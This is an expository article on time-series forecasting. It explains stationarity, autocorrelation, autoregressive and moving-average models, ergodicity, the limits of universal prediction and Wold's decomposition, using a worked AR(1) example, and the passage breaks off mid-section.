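# Why forecasting from autocorrelation needs stationarity, and what goes wrong without it

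## Time series, autocorrelation and stationarity

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as a country's yearly unemployment rate or a river's daily height. In many series, neighbouring values are similar. The correlation between values of a series a fixed number of steps apart is called its autocorrelation, and the number of steps is called the lag. If high values have usually followed high values, and the latest value is high, a forecaster can predict that the next one will probably be high too. This prediction assumes that the series will keep depending on its own past in the same way. Stationarity makes that assumption precise enough to use and, to some extent, to check.

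In *Modelling our Changing World*, Castle and Hendry (2019) compare the UK unemployment rate from 1860 to 2017 with computer-generated random numbers. Unemployment stayed above its long-run average of about 5% from 1922 to 1939 and stayed low from 1945 to 1975, so one year's rate predicted the next fairly well. Rates many years apart were negatively correlated because of the long swings between high and low. The random numbers had no such pattern, and their correlations were all small enough to be due to chance.

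### One history of a random process

Statisticians treat the recorded numbers y₁, …, yₙ as one realisation of a stochastic process, which is a sequence of random variables Y₁, Y₂, …. The same process could have produced different numbers, and each value may influence the next. *Stochastic Processes*, a textbook chapter, contrasts this with random sampling from a population. A pollster can reach independent respondents in any order, but reordering a time series would lose the relationships between values that the analyst wants to capture.

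Four quantities describe such a process:

- The mean at date t is μₜ = E[Yₜ], the average of Yₜ over all the histories that the process could have produced (not an average over time).
- The variance is Var(Yₜ) = E[(Yₜ − μₜ)²], and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical distance from the mean.
- The autocovariance at lag j is Cov(Yₜ, Yₜ₋ⱼ) = E[(Yₜ − μₜ)(Yₜ₋ⱼ − μₜ₋ⱼ)], which is positive if values j steps apart tend to lie on the same side of their means.
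- The autocorrelation at lag j is that autocovariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1.

The last two measure only linear dependence, so a series can have no autocorrelation and still depend on its past nonlinearly.

Each of these quantities has a subscript t because it can change from date to date. The process could have a different mean on every date, and we could not estimate all of those means from a record with one value per date. Under stationarity, these quantities do not depend on t, which makes it possible to estimate them from a single history.

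### Strict and weak stationarity

A process is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of any stretch of it is the same wherever the stretch begins. In symbols, for every length k and all numbers a₀, …, aₖ, the probability

P(Yₜ ≤ a₀, Yₜ₊₁ ≤ a₁, …, Yₜ₊ₖ ≤ aₖ)

does not depend on t. The same then holds for values with gaps between them. The trio (Y₁, Y₅, Y₇), for example, has the same joint distribution as (Y₁₂, Y₁₆, Y₁₈). The values may depend on each other as strongly as one likes, provided that the dependence is a matter of their spacing and not of the calendar.

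Weak stationarity, which many textbooks call covariance stationarity, asks only for three things:

E[Yₜ] = μ for every t

Var(Yₜ) = γ₀ < ∞ for every t

Cov(Yₜ, Yₜ₋ⱼ) = γⱼ for every t, where γⱼ depends only on the lag j

The autocorrelation at lag j then simplifies to ρⱼ = γⱼ/γ₀.

Strict stationarity does not imply weak stationarity unless the variance is finite. *Analysis of a Single Time Series*, a chapter of notes on financial econometrics, gives the standard counterexample of independent draws from a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Every draw follows the same distribution, so the sequence is strictly stationary, but extreme values are so common that the variance is infinite and the sequence is not weakly stationary.

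Weak stationarity does not imply strict stationarity either, because it constrains only means, variances and covariances. Suppose a process takes values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 on even dates, and takes the value +1 or −1 with equal probability on odd dates, with all the draws independent. The mean is always 0, the variance is always 1 and the autocovariances between different dates are all zero, but the distribution alternates between even and odd dates. Weak stationarity does imply strict stationarity if all the joint distributions of the process are normal, because means and covariances completely determine a normal distribution.

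Weak stationarity is the useful version for forecasting from autocorrelation, because the best linear forecast depends only on means, variances and autocovariances. From here on, "stationary" means weakly stationary.

A series is stationary when the rules behind its movement stay the same over time, so that one long stretch looks much like another and the exact dates hardly matter. Castle and Hendry warn that the technical term does not mean "unmoving", as in a traffic jam. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, includes among its examples of stationary series the yearly number of Canadian lynx furs traded by the Hudson Bay Company. That number rises and falls enormously, because lynx multiply until they outrun their food, their population collapses, and it grows again once the food recovers. But these cycles have no fixed length, so nobody could say in advance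 that some distant year will be a peak, and the mean need not depend on the date.

### White noise, autoregression, moving average and random walk

White noise is the simplest stationary process and the raw material for the others:

Yₜ = εₜ, where E[εₜ] = 0, Var(εₜ) = σ² and Cov(εₜ, εₜ₋ⱼ) = 0 for every j ≥ 1.

The name "white noise" comes from electrical engineering, where it means the absence of any signal, like the static between radio stations. Past values of white noise don't improve a linear forecast of it. They may still help in other ways, because the definition requires zero correlation, not independence. In some financial models, for example, past values help predict the likely size of the next shock but not its direction.

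A first-order autoregression, or AR(1), adds dependence on the previous value:

Yₜ − μ = φ(Yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ, with −1 < φ < 1.

Each deviation from the mean is a fraction φ of the previous deviation plus a new white-noise term. This term is the innovation, the difference between the new value and its best linear forecast from past values. If the process began so long ago that its starting value no longer matters, it is stationary. Taking variances gives Var(Yₜ) = φ²Var(Yₜ₋₁) + σ². Under stationarity, both variances equal γ₀, so γ₀ = σ²/(1 − φ²). A similar step gives the autocorrelations, ρⱼ = φʲ, which shrink by the same factor with each extra lag.

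For example, an AR(1) with mean 50, φ = 0.8 and innovations with a standard deviation of 3 has the equation Yₜ = 10 + 0.8Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, since 50 × (1 − 0.8) = 10. Its variance is 9/(1 − 0.64) = 25, so the series is typically about 5 away from 50, although each innovation is only about 3 in size. The autocorrelations are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 at the first three lags, and fall to about 0.11 by lag 10. Suppose the last observation is 60, two standard deviations above the mean.

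A first-order moving average, or MA(1), makes each value depend on the previous shock instead of the previous value:

Yₜ = μ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁.

Here the dependence stops dead after one step. *Time Series Models* derives a lag-one autocorrelation of θ/(1 + θ²), which can never exceed one half in size, and zero at every longer lag. Such processes arise easily by accident. If monthly returns on a share are white noise around a constant mean and an analyst computes a two-month return every month, each figure shares one month with the figure before it, and the new series has an autocorrelation of exactly one half at lag one. (The moving average that people use to smooth a chart is a different thing with the same name.)

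The random walk looks like a small change to the AR(1), with φ equal to 1:

Yₜ = Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

Starting from a fixed value Y₀ and substituting repeatedly,

Yₜ = Y₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ

Var(Yₜ) = σ² + σ² + … + σ² = tσ².

The variance depends on t, so the process is not stationary, even though its mean stays at Y₀. With shocks of standard deviation 3, the random walk has a standard deviation of 15 after 25 steps and 30 after 100 steps, while that of the AR(1) above stays at 5. This is because a shock of 3 shrinks to about 0.3 after ten steps in the AR(1) but remains 3 in the random walk. As φ approaches 1, the variance of the AR(1) rises steeply, from 25 at φ = 0.8 to about 47 at 0.9 and about 452 at 0.99, and at φ = 1 the formula no longer applies.

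### Long-run and conditional values

Stationarity keeps the long-run (unconditional) mean and variance constant. These describe the series at a date for which we have no recent information, and in the numerical example they are 50 and 25. A forecaster, however, knows that the last value was 60. Given that value, the next one has a mean of 50 + 0.8 × (60 − 50) = 58 and a variance of 9, since only the new innovation is unknown.

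The conditional mean changes with every observation. If the last value had been 40, it would have been 42. This is consistent with stationarity, whose three conditions concern only the long-run quantities, and it is why a stationary series can be predictable at all. The last value becomes less useful for forecasts further ahead. *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model* shows that, as the forecast horizon grows, the conditional mean of an AR(1) returns to the long-run mean and the variance of the forecast error rises to the long-run variance.

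### Mean squared forecast error

To compare forecasts one needs a measure of how wrong they are. Hitchcock, in *STAT 520*, a course on forecasting and time series, calls the date t from which the forecaster looks ahead the forecast origin. If Ŷₜ₊ₕ is the forecast for h steps later, its mean squared forecast error is

E[(Yₜ₊ₕ − Ŷₜ₊ₕ)²].

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 6 counts as much as four errors of 3. The measure equals the variance of the forecast error plus the square of its average, so a forecast can do badly because the future is noisy or because the forecast is too high or too low on average. No forecast beats the conditional mean by this measure, as *Forecasting*, a chapter of lecture notes, states in its first proposition.

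In the numerical case, one can compare the conditional mean with two simpler rules. The first always predicts the long-run mean of 50. The second, the no-change forecast, predicts that every future value will equal the latest one.

| Forecast of the next value | Mean squared error when the latest value is 60 | Average over all possible latest values |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean (58) | 9 | 9 |
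| No change (60) | 13 | 10 |
| Long-run mean (50) | 73 | 25 |

The 9 in every row is the variance of the coming innovation, which no forecast can remove. In the middle column, the rest of each entry is the squared distance between the forecast and 58, which is 4 for the no-change forecast and 64 for the long-run mean. Using the autocorrelation cuts the average squared error from 25 to 9, but the no-change forecast reduces it almost as much without estimating anything.

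### How stationarity fails

All the figures in the table depend on the mean staying at 50, φ at 0.8 and the innovation standard deviation at 3. A real series can be non-stationary in several ways.

- With a trend, the mean moves steadily with the date, as in Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + εₜ, where it rises by β₁ at each step.
- With a unit root, the property that a random walk has, shocks never die out, so the level has no fixed mean to return to.
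- In a location shift the mean moves to a new level and stays there, and Castle and Hendry point to the large fall in UK birth rates after the introduction of oral contraception.
- A changing variance makes the swings wider or narrower even if their centre stays where it was.
- A changing autocorrelation alters how strongly one value bears on the next: if φ fell from 0.8 to 0.5 in the numerical case, the mean would still be 50, but the next value after 60 would average 55 and not 58.
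- Seasonality ties the mean to the calendar, as in Australia's quarterly beer production, and unlike the lynx cycle it puts the peaks at known dates.

Economists call any lasting change in the parameters of a process a structural break, so a location shift and a lasting fall in φ are both structural breaks. A series can also be non-stationary in several ways at once. OTexts rules out Australia's monthly gas production as stationary because of its trend, seasonal pattern and growing variance. A change in one parameter can also affect other properties of the series. The fall in φ to 0.5 would also cut the long-run variance from 25 to 12, with no change in the shocks themselves.

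Castle and Hendry regard stationarity as the exception in social and environmental data. They suggest asking whether it matters that an event happened in 1914, 1929, 1945 or 2008. For most economic series the date does matter, which is a clear sign that the series is not stationary.

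## How stationarity lets past autocorrelation predict the future

In the numerical example, we calculated the forecast of 58 using a known mean of 50 and a known φ of 0.8. A real forecaster knows neither and must forecast Yₙ₊₁ from a single record, Y₁, …, Yₙ. The autocovariances determine the best linear forecast, and under stationarity they are the same in the future as in the past. Estimating them from a single record also requires a property called ergodicity.

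### The normal equations

A linear forecast from the last p values has the form

Ŷₙ₊₁ = μ + α₁(Yₙ − μ) + α₂(Yₙ₋₁ − μ) + … + αₚ(Yₙ₋ₚ₊₁ − μ),

and the task is to find the weights α₁, …, αₚ with the smallest mean squared error. Gerencsér, Vágó and Gerencsér, in *Financial time series*, a set of lecture notes, get them from a geometric condition: at the best weights, the forecast error is uncorrelated with every past value used in the forecast. To see why, suppose that the error e still had a covariance c with one of those values, whose deviation from the mean is u. Adding a small multiple δu to the forecast would change the mean squared error from E[e²] to

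E[(e − δu)²] = E[e²] − 2δc + δ²E[u²],

which is smaller than E[e²] if δ is small and has the same sign as c. The original weights were therefore not the best ones.

With two past values, the condition gives two equations:

Cov(Yₙ₊₁, Yₙ) = α₁Var(Yₙ) + α₂Cov(Yₙ₋₁, Yₙ)

Cov(Yₙ₊₁, Yₙ₋₁) = α₁Cov(Yₙ, Yₙ₋₁) + α₂Var(Yₙ₋₁)

Apart from the common mean μ, nothing so far depends on stationarity.

### Where stationarity enters

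The right-hand sides involve only dates in the record, but the left-hand sides involve Yₙ₊₁, which nobody has seen yet. Under stationarity, Cov(Yₙ₊₁, Yₙ) equals γ₁, which is also the covariance of Yₙ with Yₙ₋₁, of Yₙ₋₁ with Yₙ₋₂, and of every other neighbouring pair in the record. The forecaster can therefore replace the covariance between tomorrow's value and today's with the covariance of past pairs at the same lag. Doing this throughout gives

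γ₁ = α₁γ₀ + α₂γ₁

γ₂ = α₁γ₁ + α₂γ₀

and, for p past values,

γⱼ = α₁γⱼ₋₁ + α₂γⱼ₋₂ + … + αₚγⱼ₋ₚ for j = 1, …, p,

where a negative lag has the same autocovariance as the positive one. These are the normal equations, also known as the Yule–Walker equations when the process is an autoregression. They have exactly one solution unless the past of the series predicts it without any error.

Without stationarity, each pair of dates may have its own covariance, and a record of 100 values contains 4,950 pairs. For the covariance between dates 6 and 7, the record provides only one product, (Y₇ − μ₇)(Y₆ − μ₆), and computing it requires two means that the forecaster does not know. Averaging the products of all 99 neighbouring pairs would estimate the average of 99 different covariances. The forecast needs the covariance between dates 100 and 101, which may be far from that average.

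The same difficulty affects all forecasts, linear or not. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, points out that the usual notation for an expectation doesn't show which distribution is being averaged over. The conditional mean has the smallest mean squared error only if it is computed from the distribution of the next value. If distributions can change, Hendry writes, this takes "a crystal ball". Forecasts that leave out relevant information are still right on average if the distributions stay constant, though they are less accurate.

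In the numerical example, γ₀ = 25, γ₁ = 20 and γ₂ = 16. A forecast from one past value uses the single equation 20 = 25α₁, which gives α₁ = 0.8. A forecast from two past values uses 20 = 25α₁ + 20α₂ and 16 = 20α₁ + 25α₂, which give α₁ = 0.8 and α₂ = 0. Earlier values don't improve the forecast of an AR(1) once the latest value is known.

The overlapping two-month returns from the previous section have an autocorrelation of one half at lag one and zero beyond it, so the equations (after dividing by γ₀) are ½ = α₁ + ½α₂ and 0 = ½α₁ + α₂. The weights are 2/3 and −1/3. The older return gets a weight even though it has no correlation with the next one, because it helps to separate the two months covered by the latest return, only one of which will also count in the next return. Including the older return lowers the mean squared error from 75% to 67% of the variance. Using more past values would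 bring it down towards 50%, the error of the forecast from the whole infinite past. *Stochastic signals and systems* (2020), a set of lecture slides, proves that such convergence holds for every stationary series.

### Ergodicity

The obvious way to estimate μ and γⱼ is to average over time:

Ȳ = (Y₁ + … + Yₙ)/n

γ̂ⱼ = (1/n) × the sum of (Yₜ − Ȳ)(Yₜ₋ⱼ − Ȳ) over t = j + 1, …, n

But μ and γⱼ are averages over all possible histories, and only one of them took place. A stationary process is ergodic if averages over time in one history converge to the averages over histories as the record grows. For the mean, this is Birkhoff's theorem, which Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, cite as a classical result: in a stationary ergodic sequence, the sample mean converges to the true mean with probability one. (The theorem requires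 strict stationarity, as do the results on universal forecasting at the end of this section.)

Stationarity alone is not enough. Consider a random constant plus noise,

Yₜ = A + εₜ,

where A takes one random value for the whole history, with mean 50 and variance 16, and εₜ is independent noise with variance 9. The mean is 50 and the variance 25 at every date, and the autocovariance is 16 at every lag, so the series is stationary. Suppose that A happens to be 54. The sample mean then converges to 54, however long one waits, and the sample autocovariances converge to 0 instead of 16, because subtracting the sample mean removes A. The record looks exactly like white noise around 54. Nobody could tell from it that A might have been 47, so a single record cannot show whether the process behind it is ergodic.

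This makes little difference to the forecast here. With the true autocovariances, the normal equations give each of p past values the weight 16/(9 + 16p). For p = 100 the weights add up to 0.994, so the forecast is almost exactly the average of those values. A forecaster who took the record for white noise around 54 would make practically the same forecast. Györfi and colleagues point out that a non-ergodic stationary series is a mixture of ergodic ones, and conclude that ergodicity is not vital for prediction. A forecaster can learn the component that produced the record without learning the mixture. The mixture matters if the forecaster applies the estimates to a different history, for example by using one patient's heart rate record to forecast another patient's.

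A simple condition on the autocovariances decides whether the sample mean converges to μ. The variance of Ȳ is the average of all n² covariances between values in the record. Györfi and Sancetta, in *An open problem on strongly consistent learning of the best prediction*, state the result: the mean squared error of the sample mean goes to zero if and only if

(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₙ)/n → 0.

For the random constant plus noise, this average is always 16, and the variance of the sample mean never falls below 16. For the AR(1), the autocovariances sum to at most 25 × 4 = 100, so their average is at most 100/n and the condition holds.

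The sample mean converges to the true mean if the autocovariances fall to zero as the lag increases, but it can also converge when they don't. Gerencsér and colleagues use a regular wave with a random starting point as an example of a perfectly predictable stationary series. Its autocovariances oscillate forever, but they average out to zero, so the sample mean converges. If the wave's height is also random, but fixed within each history, the sample mean still converges to the true mean, while the sample variance settles at a value that depends on the height in that history. Convergence of the sample mean therefore doesn't guarantee that the sample autocovariances converge to the true ones. If all the joint distributions of a stationary series are normal, however, autocovariances that fall to zero are enough to make the series fully ergodic.

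### Effective sample size and sampling error

Convergence in the long run doesn't tell a forecaster how good the estimates are after 100 observations. Zięba (2010), in *Effective number of observations and unbiased estimators of variance for autocorrelated data*, gives the variance of the sample mean as

Var(Ȳ) = (γ₀/n) × [1 + 2 × the sum of (1 − k/n)ρₖ over k = 1, …, n − 1].

For independent observations the bracket equals 1. In general, dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean equally well. For a long record of an AR(1), the autocorrelations φ, φ², φ³, … add up to φ/(1 − φ), so the bracket is close to (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) and

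effective sample size ≈ n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

At φ = 0.8, 100 observations are worth about 11 independent ones for estimating the mean. The standard error of the mean is then about 5/√11 = 1.5, three times the 0.5 computed by treating the observations as independent. Reducing it to 0.5 would take about 900 observations.

Measuring more often within the same period doesn't solve the problem, because values closer together in time are also more strongly correlated. Zięba gives the example of electrical noise whose autocorrelation fades over about a quarter of a second. The effective sample size for 286 seconds of this noise can't exceed about 600, even with tens of thousands of measurements. Negative autocorrelation increases the effective sample size. At φ = −0.8, values above the mean tend to be followed by values below it, so the deviations cancel and 100 observations count as about 900 independent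 ones.

Autocorrelation also makes a series look less variable than it is. The sample mean shifts with the swings in the record, so deviations from it are smaller than deviations from the true mean. On average, the sample variance γ̂₀ is below the true variance by exactly the variance of Ȳ. For 100 observations of the AR(1), whose true variance is 25, the sample variance averages about 23.

For the autocovariances, Györfi and Sancetta derive the mean squared error in the case of a normally distributed series with a known mean. In a long record it is approximately

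(1/n) × the sum of (γₘ² + γₘ₊ⱼγₘ₋ⱼ) over all positive and negative lags m.

For the lag-one autocovariance in the numerical example, this gives a standard error of about 7 around a true value of 20. The estimate of the lag-one autocorrelation is much more precise, because it is a ratio whose numerator and denominator tend to be too high or too low together. Its large-sample standard error is √((1 − φ²)/n), or 0.06 around the true 0.8. At lag ten, however, the standard error is 0.21 around a true autocorrelation of 0.11, so a plot of estimated autocorrelations may show sizeable values at long lags by chance.

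An error of 0.06 in φ moves the forecast from 60 by 0.6, because 60 is ten above the mean. An error of 1.5 in the mean moves it by only 0.3, because the mean has a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in the next-step forecast. Together, errors of this size raise the mean squared error from 9 to about 9.4, so most of the uncertainty still comes from the next innovation. Hendry observes that in a stationary world forecasts would be about as accurate as the model's fit to past data, which is roughly true here with 100 observations and two unknown parameters.

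But ergodicity alone does not guarantee any rate of convergence. Györfi and Sancetta note that, for any given rate, there is a stationary ergodic process whose sample mean converges more slowly. If the autocorrelations fall only like 1/√j, a record a hundred times as long has an effective sample size only about ten times as large. The formula for the AR(1) is valid because its autocorrelations shrink by a constant factor at each step.

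### Forecasting several steps ahead

Forecasting h steps ahead uses the same equations, with γₕ, γₕ₊₁, … replacing γ₁, γ₂, … on the left. For the AR(1), the latest value gets the weight γₕ/γ₀ = φʰ and earlier values again get zero weight. Starting from 60, the forecast is 50 + 0.8ʰ × 10, or 58, 56.4 and 55.1 for the next three steps.

The errors accumulate as follows. Applying the equation of the process twice gives

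Yₙ₊₂ − 50 = 0.64(Yₙ − 50) + 0.8εₙ₊₁ + εₙ₊₂.

The forecaster knows the first term on the right but not the other two, whose combined variance is 0.64 × 9 + 9 = 14.8. A three-step forecast has one more unknown innovation, so its error variance is 9 × (1 + 0.64 + 0.41) = 18.4. At h steps, the error variance is 25 × (1 − 0.64ʰ). The table adds 95% intervals, which assume normally distributed innovations and known parameters.

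| Steps ahead | Forecast | Error variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 9.0 | 52.1 to 63.9 |
| 2 | 56.4 | 14.8 | 48.9 to 63.9 |
| 3 | 55.1 | 18.4 | 46.7 to 63.5 |
| 5 | 53.3 | 22.3 | 44.0 to 62.5 |
| 10 | 51.1 | 24.7 | 41.3 to 60.8 |
| Very many | 50.0 | 25.0 | 40.2 to 59.8 |

The forecasts return to the mean, μ, because the weight on the latest value falls towards zero as the autocovariance γₕ does. After three steps, the forecast is about half its initial distance from the mean. The series itself will keep swinging around 50 as widely as before, but nobody can tell far in advance whether it will be above or below that mean.

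The intervals stop widening for the same reason. Always predicting 50 has a mean squared error of 25, the long-run variance, so the error of the best linear forecast never exceeds 25. Using the autocorrelation reduces this error by a share ρₕ², which is 64% at one step, 41% at two, 26% at three and about 1% at ten. For a random walk with the same innovations, the forecast stays at 60 at every horizon and its error variance grows without limit.

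Errors in the estimated mean matter more at longer horizons. The mean has weight 1 − 0.8ʰ in the forecast, so an error of 1.5, one standard error, shifts the forecast by 0.3 at one step ahead and by about 1.3 at ten.

### The limits of learning from one record

The normal equations give the best linear forecast, but the conditional mean may be better. Györfi and colleagues give the example Yₜ = √|Yₜ₋₁| + εₜ with independent noise, where the forecast √|Yₜ₋₁| beats every linear one. For normally distributed series the two forecasts are the same, because the conditional mean is a linear function of the past, as *Nonparametric sequential prediction of time series* (2008) notes. For other series, it would be useful to have a method that learns the conditional mean from the data, whatever its form.

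In the 1970s, the information theorist Tom Cover asked whether such a method exists for stationary ergodic series of zeros and ones. For these series, the conditional mean is the probability that the next value is 1, given all the values so far. A long enough record shows how often any pattern occurs, but the method must estimate these frequencies fast enough that the gap between the estimated and true conditional probability goes to zero, with probability one, for every such process. *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series* (Morvai and Weiss, 2007) surveys the work that followed Cover's question.

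Bailey proved in 1976 that no method can do this, and Ryabko found a simpler argument in 1988. Since Bailey never published the proof and Ryabko only sketched one, Györfi and colleagues wrote out a short version in 1998. They proved that for any method there is a stationary ergodic series of zeros and ones for which, with probability at least 1/8, the estimate is wrong by at least 1/4 at infinitely many dates.

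They build the series from a hidden process that moves among the states 0, 1, 2, 3, …. From 0 it goes to 1 and then to 2. From 2 or any higher state, it moves up one state or returns to 0 with equal probability. The forecaster sees only a label for each state. States 0 and 1 have the label 0, the even states from 2 upwards have the label 1, and the builder of the counterexample is free to choose the labels of the odd states from 3 upwards.

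Suppose the process started at 0 and has just reached state 6 for the first time. It has never been in state 7, so the record contains no information about that state's label. The next value will be 0 if the process falls back, and the label of 7 if it climbs, so the true probability of a 1 is one half if the label is 1 and zero if it is 0. If the method's estimate is at least 1/4, the builder chooses 0, and otherwise 1, so the estimate is wrong by at least 1/4. The estimate may depend on the path that led to state 6. The builder therefore compares the paths on which it is at least 1/4 with those on which it is lower, and chooses the label that makes the estimate wrong on the more probable group. Since the process starts at 0 with probability 1/4, it both starts there and defeats the method at this step with probability at least 1/8. The builder does the same at every even state. The process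 keeps reaching new states, although more and more rarely, so the method keeps having to predict without any information about the next label.

The process that defeats a method is constructed after the method is chosen, so the theorem does not imply that any particular process is impossible to learn. Narrower aims also remain achievable. If the series takes finitely many values and the forecast uses only the last N observations, it is enough to count what followed the same N values in the past. For a linear forecast from a fixed number p of past values, the weights estimated by least squares converge to the right ones if the series is stationary and ergodic with finite variance. The problem comes from trying to use the entire past of an arbitrary process. With real-valued series, it can arise even when estimating the conditional mean given only the latest value, because the process may keep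 taking values it has never taken before. Györfi and Sancetta asked in 2014 whether a method could succeed for all normally distributed stationary ergodic series, which was then an open question.

A weaker guarantee holds on average over time. Morvai and Weiss (2011), in *Nonparametric sequential prediction for stationary processes*, construct a single method that works for every stationary ergodic series with finite variance. It finds the last time the most recent pattern of rounded values occurred, records the value that came next, and repeats the search with longer and longer patterns. The forecast is the average of the recorded values. The squared gap between this forecast and the conditional mean, averaged over all dates so far, goes to zero with probability one, so the average squared forecast error converges to the lowest level that a forecaster who knew the process completely could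 reach.

An average of this kind allows large gaps at infinitely many dates, as long as those dates become a vanishing share of the total, and the forecaster does not know which dates they are. One alternative is to forecast only at dates that the method selects. Morvai and Weiss describe such a scheme for series of zeros and ones, and its gaps go to zero across all of the selected dates. But for any series that retains some randomness, those dates become rare extremely quickly, since the k-th one lies beyond a tower of exponentials whose height grows with k. In 2011 Morvai and Weiss still regarded it as an important open problem whether a method could select almost all dates and be reliable at every date it selected.

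Universal forecasting is also impossible for some wider classes of series. In *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary predictor exists is impossible*, Ryabko and Ryabko (2015) considered all sources, stationary or not, that at least one stationary ergodic predictor can forecast with an error that goes to zero. They proved that no single predictor can do this for all of them.

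## Wold's decomposition and the moving-average form of a stationary series

The forecasts so far have been weighted sums of past values. A forecaster can also write them as weighted sums of past innovations, the errors of earlier one-step forecasts. For the AR(1) in the numerical example, this takes only repeated substitution:

Yₜ − 50 = εₜ + 0.8(Yₜ₋₁ − 50)

= εₜ + 0.8εₜ₋₁ + 0.64(Yₜ₋₂ − 50)

= εₜ + 0.8εₜ₋₁ + 0.64εₜ₋₂ + 0.51εₜ₋₃ + …

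An innovation from j steps ago has weight 0.8ʲ. In 1938 the statistician Herman Wold proved that every stationary series has a moving-average form like this one, apart from a component that the past predicts perfectly. The form separates innovations that have already happened from future ones, so it gives the forecast and its error variance at every horizon.

### The theorem

Let Yₜ be a stationary series with mean μ whose past does not predict it perfectly. Then

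Yₜ − μ = εₜ + ψ₁εₜ₋₁ + ψ₂εₜ₋₂ + … + dₜ,

under these conditions:

- εₜ is the innovation, the error of the best linear forecast of Yₜ from its whole infinite past, and the innovations are white noise with a variance σ² greater than zero.
- The weights ψⱼ do not depend on the date, and their squares have a finite sum.
- dₜ has mean zero and no correlation with the innovation of any date, and a linear function of past values of the series predicts it without error.

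Triacca adds in *The Wold Decomposition Theorem* that the weights and innovations are unique. Other white-noise shocks may generate the same series, but they are not its linear forecast errors.

The condition on the squares keeps the variance finite. Because the innovations are uncorrelated, the variance of the weighted sum is σ²(1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + …). A random walk that had been running forever would have a weight of 1 on every past innovation, so its variance would be infinite.

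Gerencsér and colleagues illustrate the weights with a car on an uneven road. Each bump keeps the car's body moving for a while, so the body's height at any moment is a weighted sum of recent bumps, and the weights depend on the suspension.

### The proof

In *Wold Representation Theorem*, Christiano constructs the innovations, the weights and the remainder dₜ from the series itself. The construction starts by forecasting the deviation xₜ = Yₜ − μ from its previous n values. As n grows, these forecasts converge to x̂ₜ, the best linear forecast from the whole past. Christiano assumes this convergence, which holds for every stationary series. The innovation is the forecast error, εₜ = xₜ − x̂ₜ. In a shorter version of the proof in *Introduction to VARs*, Mikusheva and Schrimpf (2007) point out that, under stationarity, the forecast x̂ₜ has the same weights at every date. The innovations therefore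 all have the same variance, σ².

The innovations are uncorrelated with each other. The error of a best linear forecast is uncorrelated with the values used in the forecast, so εₜ is uncorrelated with xₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₂ and all older values. An earlier innovation such as εₜ₋₃ is a linear combination of xₜ₋₃ and older values, so εₜ is uncorrelated with it too. This step does not require stationarity.

The weights come from a second projection, this time of xₜ on its present and past innovations. Since the innovations are uncorrelated, each weight has an equation of its own:

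ψⱼ = E[xₜεₜ₋ⱼ]/σ².

For j = 0 this gives ψ₀ = 1, because xₜ = x̂ₜ + εₜ and εₜ is uncorrelated with x̂ₜ. The other weights depend only on j because the series is stationary, which means that εₜ₋ⱼ combines the values up to date t − j in the same way for every t and its covariance with xₜ depends only on j. In the numerical example, E[xₜεₜ₋₂] is 0.64 × 9, and dividing by the innovation variance of 9 gives ψ₂ = 0.64.

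To show that the squares have a finite sum, stop after m past innovations. The part of xₜ that is left over has the variance

γ₀ − σ²(1 + ψ₁² + … + ψₘ²).

A variance can't be negative, so the sum in brackets never exceeds γ₀/σ², however large m becomes. This bound is finite because a stationary series has finite variance. A sum of squares with a finite bound converges, so the infinite weighted sum of innovations converges too. In the numerical example, the squares add up to 1/(1 − 0.64) = 25/9 ≈ 2.78, which equals γ₀/σ², so dₜ has zero variance.

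The remainder is

dₜ = xₜ − (εₜ + ψ₁εₜ₋₁ + ψ₂εₜ₋₂ + …).

dₜ is uncorrelated with innovations up to date t because it is the error of a projection on them, and with later innovations because it is built only from values up to t. It is also xₜ minus the weighted sum of innovations. When both are forecast from the values up to t − 1, the forecast of xₜ misses by εₜ, and so does the forecast of the weighted sum, since the past values determine all the other innovations in it. The two errors cancel, so the forecast of dₜ is exact. With values only up to t − 2, both forecasts miss by εₜ + ψ₁εₜ₋₁, and the errors cancel again. Christiano continues backwards in this way to show that the values before any date, however remote, are enough to determine dₜ.

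### A wave of random height

The predictable part is easiest to understand from an example:

dₜ = A cos(λt) + B sin(λt).

The frequency λ is fixed. A and B are random numbers with mean zero and the same variance s², uncorrelated with each other and with the innovations. Each history has one draw of A and one of B, which set the height and the starting point of its wave. The mean of dₜ is zero at every date, and the autocovariance is

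E[dₜdₜ₋ⱼ] = s²[cos(λt)cos(λ(t − j)) + sin(λt)sin(λ(t − j))] = s²cos(λj),

which depends only on the lag. So the series is stationary, and yet two past values predict the next one exactly:

dₜ = 2cos(λ)dₜ₋₁ − dₜ₋₂.

For a wave that repeats every 12 steps, 2cos(λ) is 1.73. If the last two values are 2 and 3.46, the next is 1.73 × 3.46 − 2 = 4, the top of the wave. Such a series is usually called "deterministic", but Triacca uses the same kind of example to warn that this doesn't mean non-random. Nobody knows the wave's height before the history begins. The random constant A of the previous section, which kept one value throughout each history, is the case λ = 0.

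A forecaster who observes the wave mixed with noise can't directly observe two exact values of dₜ. But the wave repeats forever and the noise does not, so averaging over more and more past cycles removes the noise, and a forecaster with the infinite past can recover the wave exactly.

A time trend cannot be the predictable part of Wold's decomposition, even though two past values predict a straight line exactly (dₜ = 2dₜ₋₁ − dₜ₋₂). A trend makes the mean depend on the date, as Christiano notes, so the series is not stationary. If the slope B is random with mean zero, the series Bt has mean zero at every date, but its variance is t² times the variance of B and so still depends on the date. The forecaster must therefore remove any trend, and any seasonal pattern with known peaks, before applying the theorem.

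### Forecasts and error variances from the weights

At the forecast origin n, the value h steps ahead is

xₙ₊ₕ = (εₙ₊ₕ + ψ₁εₙ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + ψₕ₋₁εₙ₊₁) + (ψₕεₙ + ψₕ₊₁εₙ₋₁ + …) + dₙ₊ₕ.

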